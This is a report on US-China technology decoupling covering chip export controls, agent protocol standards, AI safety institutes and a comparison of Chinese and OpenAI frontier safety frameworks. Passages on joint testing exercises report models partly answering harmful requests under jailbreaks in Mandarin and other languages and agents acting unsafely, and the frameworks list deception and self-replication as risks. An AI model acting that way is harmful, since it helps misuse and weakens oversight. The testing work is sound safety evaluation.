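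Chinese companies also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In September 2026 OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba launched platforms for building agents within two weeks of one another, and all three adopted MCP, according to *Ungovernable By Definition*, an AI Central blog post comparing them. Huawei offered more than 5,000 general-purpose MCP components. The platforms otherwise had little in common, running on different processors and models and keeping data under different rules. Tencent Cloud (2026) had already included MCP in its agent platform in July, and Alibaba had joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which promotes open standards for agents, in August. The foundation reported having 247 member organisations and announced MCP events for Japan and China (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

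Huawei could adopt an American protocol while on the Entity List because the specification is public. Engineers also had a reason to choose it, because an agent is more useful if it can work with tools that other people have already connected.

China has meanwhile written its own version, publishing seven national standards on connecting agents in June 2026. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) describes them as a unified framework for how agents identify themselves, find one another and use outside tools. Some of the standards create identity codes for agents, and *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the series will allow agents' actions to be traced throughout. Another covers tool use, as MCP does. A developer might be able to comply with both, but the overlap would become a problem if the Chinese requirements conflicted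 with MCP and the government made them compulsory. Experts at the December 2025 meeting said that the drafts, then only technical guidance, might become mandatory standards where warranted.

### SC 42 in 2026

Both countries were still members in good standing in 2026. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026), JTC 1 held its November 2025 plenary in Chengdu, China, and its next one in São Paulo, where it asked SC 42 to help another subcommittee with a report on software that uses fewer resources. ITHome's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式 AI 治理国际标准提案* reported that by November 2026 China had 155 expert registrations in SC 42, covering all its working groups. That figure may count a person in two groups twice, so the delegation may not have grown by half since 2025.

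SC 42 met in Singapore from 20 to 24 April. The hosts expected more than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China. Singapore proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI through benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind. The proposal is closer to frontier safety than ISO/IEC 42001 is, because it concerns how a model behaves under testing.

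## American chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

While American and Chinese engineers continued to draft AI standards together in SC 42, the US government was trying to keep China from getting the chips that developers in both countries use to train their models. Export controls on these chips are the main instrument of decoupling in AI. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, and since October 2022 sellers have needed a licence to send the best ones to China. The rules have changed almost every year. Officials mostly tightened them after companies found a way round the previous version, but the Trump administration loosened them twice between July 2025 and January 2026.

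### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) distinguishes powerful AI chips from ordinary ones mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total counts as two operations.

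Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary on the latest rule in National Law Review, gives the same figure. The chip is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which results in the same TPP, so a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed on longer numbers.

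Total processing performance (TPP) does not measure memory or the links between chips, although both affect how quickly thousands of chips can train a model together. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has therefore used other measures alongside TPP, and has changed them over time.

### From the first controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

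The first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* (2022) says they differed from most earlier export controls because the United States acted alone, targeted one country and restricted essentially commercial goods. The official reasons concerned weapons and human rights abuses, but Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had recently described a broader aim. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". This is a fairly pure example of race framing, because it judges the policy by the size of the American lead rather than by what China's armed forces can do.

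Under the 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence only if it was powerful and could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China versions with slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added one for "performance density", a chip's processing power relative to its area. BIS also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, which fell below the new limits.

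The 2023 rules also required a licence for chips "for" a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. It was unclear whether this included chips that a Malaysian data centre bought and rented to a Chinese company, but many people assumed it did not. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it was for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

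That month the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed advanced chips worldwide. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Close allies could buy almost freely, and China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy nothing. The countries in between, including India, Israel and Poland, had national caps that BIS measured in TPP. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The rule also controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

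Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. Shortly before that date, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports. The administration had no replacement ready, and the rental question remained unresolved for another year and a half.

### The reversals on the H20 and H200

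In April 2025 US officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, although the company had designed the chip to avoid needing one. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on stock it had planned to sell there, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Nvidia CEO meets with Chinese trade officials in Beijing* (2025). In July the administration changed course and said it would grant the licences. But in August the Chinese government warned AI companies to avoid the H20 because of concerns about the chip's security and quality, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

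President Trump went further on 8 December 2025 by announcing that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP by Nvidia's specifications. A BIS rule in January 2026 set the conditions. The seller must show that Chinese orders will not cause shortages for American customers, and the rule caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive (Federal Register, 2026). An independent US laboratory must test samples, the law firm Pillsbury notes, and the buyer must keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

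BIS reviews licence applications case by case only for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed, according to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026). AMD's MI325X just qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so BIS will normally refuse a licence to sell it to China.

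Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the same argument to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026. He said that "America must win the global AI competition" and that the country would do best if the world's AI ran on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The hearing was called "Protecting America's AI Advantage" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026), and committee members attacked Huang over chips that had reached China. Both sides wanted America to win but disagreed about whether selling chips to China would help. Framing AI as a race could not settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on how quickly China can make good chips of its own.

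### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released a rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, on the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage saying that officials wanted to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. The official reasons for the controls in 2022 had concerned weapons and human rights.

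A seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre abroad that gives, or will give, a company based in China access to more than 12 million TPP. The same applies to companies based in Macau or in any of the more than 20 other countries under American arms embargoes, and to foreign subsidiaries of all these companies. Dividing 12 million by the H100's 15,832 gives just under 758, so 758 H100s are enough to cross the line. They would fill 95 servers of eight chips each. With newer chips it takes fewer, by National Law Review's estimates:

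| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A company that rented a Beijing developer 500 H100s in Malaysia and 400 more at a linked site in Thailand would need a licence. Each site is below the limit, but BIS adds linked sites together, which gives about 14.2 million TPP. If the developer rented only 700 chips in total, or about 11.1 million TPP, the new control would not apply, but the 2023 rules still might. BIS now says that those rules have always covered data-centre capacity of any size if a Chinese company uses more than half of it. National Law Review expects this to surprise many companies, since it means some past rentals were illegal.

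Sellers must collect evidence of how a data centre checks its clients and the clients' owners. If the data centre will not provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Even a data centre that already owns its chips needs a licence to take on a large Chinese customer (National Law Review, 2026). Those already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

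The rule leaves some ways for Chinese companies to use these chips. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users, and it does not cover data centres in the United States, where a Chinese company could still rent chips. BIS will also consider rental licences case by case, whereas it normally refuses direct sales of the most advanced chips to China, so a Chinese developer might get permission to rent a Blackwell chip that it could not buy.

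Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks chips sent there are especially likely to end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. The United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for approved organisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also formally ended the Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and control on model weights.

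### Megaspeed and the timing of the rule

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that started as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. Megaspeed spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, and American officials suspected it of also sending chips to China. They had been investigating it since 2024, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) reports that investigators in Singapore did not find enough evidence that Huang, the company's former chief executive, had committed a crime.

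In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market to comply with the limits, and BIS tightened its rules in October 2023 to cover both chips. Nvidia then developed the less powerful H20. The Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on H20 exports to China in April 2025, but said in July that it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump said that he would allow Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government receiving 25% of the proceeds.

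The scandal probably explains why the November rule came out that week, since it put the Commerce Department under pressure to act against chip diversion. It explains the rule's contents less well, because officials could hardly have drafted 132 pages in four days. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) had also confirmed in May that Chinese-owned companies outside China still needed licences, although it let data centres keep using the chips they had. By BIS's own account, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, which suggests that other parts of the government did not want to leave the matter to Commerce.

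### Effects on Chinese AI developers

Most evidence about the new rule comes from anonymous insiders and is only weeks old. Zhipu (Z.ai) missed its planned November release date for GLM-5.5, sources told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). *Tom's Hardware* attributed the delay to reduced access to chips, but one of the Reuters sources attributed it partly to American companies' defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is unlikely to have been the main reason the model missed its November date, though the same source expected the rule to push the release into 2027.

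The rule threatens Moonshot, another Chinese developer, more directly because Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. The company usually leaves about six months between major releases, but would expect to need a year or more if it lost all its overseas capacity. One insider said that capacity inside China could not make up the difference. Moonshot had reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia and was looking for capacity in Europe. That search makes the account more believable, although insiders at a company that is behind schedule have a reason to blame Washington.

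The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that overseas rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7% (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026). If the forecast is about right, rentals were a much larger gap in the earlier rules than smuggling. How much of the rental gap the new rule closes depends on enforcement, which has been uneven.

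Jensen Huang told senators in December that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, but that Nvidia had not knowingly sold to smugglers, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. Smuggling shows that the controls can be evaded. It also shows that Chinese buyers cannot easily get the same chips legally or replace them with domestic ones, since few would pay a smuggler otherwise, so it does not by itself prove that the controls have failed. BIS has also imposed large penalties over exports of chipmaking equipment. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American manufacturer, agreed to pay $252 million for sending machines through South Korea to a Chinese customer on the Entity List.

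### Huawei's chips

Huawei makes the best-known Chinese alternative, a family of AI chips called Ascend. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, tried to train a model on them in 2025 with encouragement from government officials. The attempt failed and delayed the model's release, Semafor reported. By late 2026 DeepSeek was rewriting its software in another attempt to move from Nvidia to Ascend, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

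Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT will perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 8,000, about half that of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Nvidia's Rubin chip is about 25 times as fast as the 950DT at running models on 4-bit numbers, and it reads its memory about five times as fast.

Huawei can make up for part of this by using more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 older Ascend chips, and analysts found it beat a 72-chip Nvidia system on some measures, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*. But China then has to manufacture more than five times as many chips for a similar result, which the American controls on chipmaking equipment were meant to make difficult.

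### Chinese countermeasures

China's most effective response has been to restrict mineral exports. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, in retaliation for another round of chip controls. American manufacturers use these materials in semiconductors and military equipment, and China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China added controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, and extended them that October. The restrictions helped persuade Washington to back down in that year's trade war.

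After Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in late October 2025, China suspended the ban and some of its other controls for a year. Both governments then seemed to understand that the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals. In Beijing's view, the November 2026 rule broke that understanding. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

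A week later China instead extended the suspension of its ban on exporting critical minerals, but only until 27 January 2027. It still requires licences for these minerals and forbids sales to American military users, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Because the extension is short, the threat of a renewed ban remains. One economist quoted by NDTV thought China's priority was to keep the controls from escalating. The United States can tighten its chip controls only as far as it is willing to risk its supply of these minerals.

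### Preserving a lead or speeding up self-reliance

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power limits how fast Chinese companies can improve their models, which were some months behind the best American ones in late 2026. The evidence on Huawei's chips supports this argument, as does Moonshot's difficulty replacing overseas capacity. Even a temporary lead may matter a great deal if the first country to build very powerful AI gains a lasting advantage, as people who describe the competition as a race often assume.

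Opponents reply that every new restriction gives Huawei more customers, because Chinese developers who would otherwise buy Nvidia chips will put up with the faults of immature alternatives and help fix them. Chinese model developers and chipmakers formed an alliance in July 2025 to make their products work together, and Moonshot now plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. An American researcher quoted in 2025 said it was only "a matter of time" before Chinese chips caught up.

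Investors seem to have believed both arguments. The day after BIS released the rule, Zhipu's shares fell 6.8%, while shares of Semiconductor Manufacturing International, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9%. The controls can slow Chinese AI developers for the next year or two and still help Chinese chipmakers over the next decade.

The Chinese government wanted its own chips anyway, which weakens the argument that the controls pushed China toward self-reliance. Its 2017 plan listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses, five years before the first of these controls, and in 2025 it warned companies against buying the H20 when Washington was willing to allow sales. Unlimited American sales would not have ended that policy. But Chinese companies kept renting Nvidia chips whenever they could, so the controls have probably changed the companies' plans more than the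 government's.

There is reasonably good evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers in the short run. It is too early to tell whether they will also produce a strong competitor to Nvidia. Washington hoped to slow Chinese developers while keeping them dependent on American chips, but its policy changes may have weakened both effects. The changes let some good chips through, which helps those developers, but made the supply so unreliable that they would be unwise to depend on it.

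### Whether CUDA and CANN are divided standards

Using a different chip also means using different software. Developers usually write a model in a general programming framework that works with many kinds of chip. A layer underneath turns each step into routines that suit a particular chip, and divides the work among thousands of chips. Nvidia chips use CUDA, which the company has developed since the 2000s, while Huawei's Ascend chips use CANN, which Huawei has made open source. A company that switches from Nvidia to Ascend has to replace any routines it wrote for CUDA, adjust how the chips share work, and check that training gives the same results.

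Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN are incompatible, but they are company products, not technical standards. AMD, another American company, has its own alternative to CUDA, and few people regard that as a geopolitical split. Developers spend time and money dealing with the duplication between CUDA and CANN, which is a clear case of decoupling, but it does not force them to follow different rules.

The use of different chips in the United States and China also has little direct effect on the standards that matter most for safety. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same requirements whichever chips a company uses. Testers can check whether a model will help with a cyberattack by giving it tasks and scoring what it does, and they can do this on either American or Chinese chips. Engineers can also convert an open-weight model from one kind of chip to the other, usually with only small numerical differences.

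The split could still spread to standards in two ways. First, China plans to have its own testing methods as well as its own chips. If Chinese engineers design their performance tests around Ascend and American engineers design theirs around Nvidia, buyers elsewhere will find it harder to compare the results. Second, a future agreement to limit large training runs might depend on chips that can report their location or activity. Nvidia has already built a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. An agreement that relied on one company's system could not cover the other's chips unless both sides first agreed on a common specification.

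American and Chinese law have already diverged further than the two countries' technology. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, on the theory that Huawei's suppliers had made them with American technology. China's Commerce Ministry answered that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law, according to SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. A Malaysian data centre could therefore face legal trouble with Washington if it buys Ascend chips, and with Beijing if it refuses them because of the American warning.

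## AI safety institutes and summits, with and without China

Countries can adopt common safety tests whichever chips they use, and the American and Chinese governments seemed ready to work toward such tests in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) announced that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed to a declaration there. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, offered more collaboration on an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023).

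The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) affirms that AI should be safe "for the good of all" and recognises that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. But it sets no test, risk threshold or reporting duty, so it is at most a promise to look for shared safety standards. The next day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

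At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu, a Chinese developer, joined American and other companies in promising to publish risk thresholds for their models. But China was again not among the governments that separately agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study and test advanced models.

These institutes formed an international network in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which chaired it. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the members wanted common ways of testing models and interpreting the results. The United States also hoped the network would help avoid a "patchwork of global governance".

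### What the joint tests found

The network has run three joint testing exercises:

| Exercise | Participants | Models and subjects | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Led by the United States, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | Small differences in method can change the result |
| February 2025 | Every member except the United States | Two open-weight models, on harmful requests in ten languages | Safeguards are usually somewhat weaker outside English |
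| July 2025 | Every member except the United States | AI agents, on data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks | Agents behave less safely than chatbots, and are harder to test |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the February 2025 exercise. The testers started with 699 English prompts, some harmless and others asking for help with things like money laundering. They translated these into nine more languages, producing more than 6,000 translations. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language then reviewed its judgments and could overrule them.

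For both models, the share of acceptable answers in every language was within about 10–15% of the English result. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. In Mandarin and several other languages, they sometimes began with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions. Singapore and Australia ran the Mandarin tests. Chinese institutions took no part, although they could presumably have supplied many more native speakers to write and check the prompts.

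In the July 2025 exercise, testers gave agents about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools, according to *International joint testing exercise* from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In English, the agents behaved safely in about 40% of cases. Even the best combinations of model and risk reached only 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise, though the comparison is rough because the models and topics were different. The two models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers in 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually too lenient. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) adds that the testers also translated the judges' instructions to see whether this changed the judges' reasoning.

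The cybersecurity tests show how easily two laboratories could get different scores from the same benchmark. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran two models with identical settings and then changed one setting at a time. One model became less accurate when the testers raised its "temperature", which makes its output more random, while the other hardly changed. Faults in the test software affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed. American and Chinese testers who never compare settings could easily get different scores for the same model.

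By February 2026 the members had agreed on eight general principles, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For instance, evaluators should state what a test is for and publish enough detail for others to repeat it. The members had not settled how much to disclose about tests of dangerous capabilities. In July they completed their first guidance document, which is for outside evaluators. It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and keeping records, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

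This guidance is the closest the network has come to a shared safety standard. It covers how to measure a model, but each government or company decides which results are unacceptable.

### Paris, Delhi and the American institute

At the Paris summit in February 2025, China joined most participants in signing a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against "excessive regulation", according to DW (2025). The British government objected that the text was vague about global governance and did not deal seriously enough with national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

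The United States and China both endorsed the Delhi summit's declaration a year later. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts 88 countries and international organisations as supporters, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. The declaration described secure and trustworthy AI as the basis for public trust but contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Signatures on such documents are a poor measure of cooperation, since China signed in Paris without joining the institute network, while Britain refused to sign but stayed in the network and later became its coordinator.

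The change in the American institute mattered more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". Under the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI kept the institute's voluntary testing agreements with companies and its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The department also told CAISI to assess "adversary AI systems", resist burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards".

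CAISI could therefore still run many of the same tests, but its official mandate now treated standards partly as a race for the United States to win. Rivalry with China explains only part of the change, since Lutnick's complaint about regulation was domestic and the administration would probably have disliked the old institute anyway. CAISI has since tested several Chinese models, which it treats as competitors' products.

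The international network also dropped "safety" from its name. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The founding statement, which the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reproduces, had described the members as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety, but the network's new purpose was measurement. In July 2026 it still had only the same ten members.

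The American centre's director lost the job in April 2026 within days of starting, and the next one resigned after a few months. The Associated Press found that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, ABC News, 2026). Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also changed its name again after President Trump ordered the executive branch in September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists almost exactly the same tasks as in 2025.

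Britain's institute has about 100 employees. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for testing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

### China's safety association and government framework

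China announced a counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), around the time of the Paris summit. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the Chinese delegation, which otherwise kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the association as an attempt to be included in international discussions after the network had formed without China.

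CnAISDA is a coalition of universities, government-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry, with Tsinghua University at the centre (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The coalition gave the government a representative for international meetings without making it choose one institution over the others.

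CnAISDA did not test models itself in 2025, but three of its members did: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some of their tests resemble Western ones, such as checking whether a model will give advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues could not always tell how good the tests were. They thought the government supported CnAISDA mainly to gain a part in global discussions, and that economic growth remained the government's priority at home. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also described obstacles to CnAISDA gaining the influence it wants.

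The government's thinking is clearer from the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The first version divided risks into those inherent in the technology, such as biased training data, and those that arise from its use, such as help with making weapons. The second version has more on the misuse of open-weight models and on humans losing control of AI. It also proposes grading a system's risk by where it operates, how capable it is and how many people use it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered it a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk.

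The framework is guidance, and it covers much more than frontier models. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, object to its emphasis on national sovereignty. They argue that Chinese officials have so far understood model safety primarily as regime security. Their best evidence is a CAICT safety benchmark with a category for "sensitive politics", which includes territorial claims and historical issues. An American institute could not adopt that part of the benchmark, but it could use Chinese tests for chemical weapons risks.

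### A Chinese and an American frontier framework compared

A frontier safety framework is a developer's plan for finding dangerous capabilities and responding to them. Anthropic and OpenAI published early examples in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a framework. None of them is Chinese, although Zhipu promised a framework in Seoul.

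The closest Chinese equivalent is a framework published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution that trains its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It came out three months after the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which makes the two easy to compare.

| | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
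|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; persuasion and manipulation; loss of control, including deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI that improves itself. OpenAI studies other risks, such as self-replication, without setting thresholds for them |
| Thresholds | A yellow line, which gives early warning, and a red line, which marks intolerable risk | "High", for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", for one that could open unprecedented routes |
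| Tests | Benchmarks and simulated tasks, interpreted in light of who might misuse the model and where it will run | Automated tests, followed where necessary by closer study, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model |
| Response at the lower threshold | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| Response at the upper threshold | Suspend development, deployment or both | Sufficient safeguards during development as well, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |

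The two plans have a similar structure and cover the same main dangers. Neither has a category for political content. If rivalry had produced separate ideas of what makes a frontier model dangerous, the plans should have differed more than they do.

OpenAI and the Shanghai laboratory disagree most clearly about persuasion. OpenAI tracked it as a catastrophic risk in its 2023 framework but dropped it from the 2025 version, choosing to address it through usage rules instead. The Shanghai laboratory kept it in its own framework. When the laboratory applied that framework to recent models in July 2025, none crossed a red line, but most were past the yellow line for persuasion. The same finding would not have triggered any safeguards under OpenAI's 2025 framework.

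The thresholds also work differently, so a regulator could not simply treat "yellow" in the Shanghai framework as equivalent to OpenAI's "High". OpenAI would rate a model High based on its ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Assessors using the Shanghai framework would also consider who could get access to the model, so in principle they might worry less about it on a closely monitored service than if anyone could download it.

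Both frameworks are voluntary, and OpenAI's lets the company relax its requirements if any other developer, American or Chinese, releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and judge that the change would not significantly increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The similarity is good evidence that safety experts in the two countries agree about the main risks, but it does not show that Chinese and American companies behave alike. Shanghai AI Laboratory cannot bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, whose models have far more users than its own, so the comparison gives little indication of what a Chinese company would do if its best model crossed a red line a week before release.

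### Whether the network should have included China

The American announcement of the network did not mention China. The simplest explanation for China's absence is that it had no safety institute in November 2024. That reason no longer held three months later, when CnAISDA appeared. CnAISDA is a loose coalition, but that should not have disqualified it, since Canada and France also built their institutes out of existing organisations.

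A second explanation is that CnAISDA does not test models and has an unclear relationship with the government. An institute that wants to compare test results would reasonably prefer a partner that runs tests. But several of CnAISDA's members do test models, and they could have joined the exercises directly, much as Kenya and France contributed tasks and tools to the exercise on agents.

Security is a more serious objection. Some tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or hacking have to stay secret, and the American institute was working closely with military and intelligence agencies. At the San Francisco meeting, it announced a task force on national-security testing that included the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. One of CnAISDA's member organisations does work for China's military industry. Another, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence,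 is on the Entity List, so an American tester might need a licence to show it an unpublished test.

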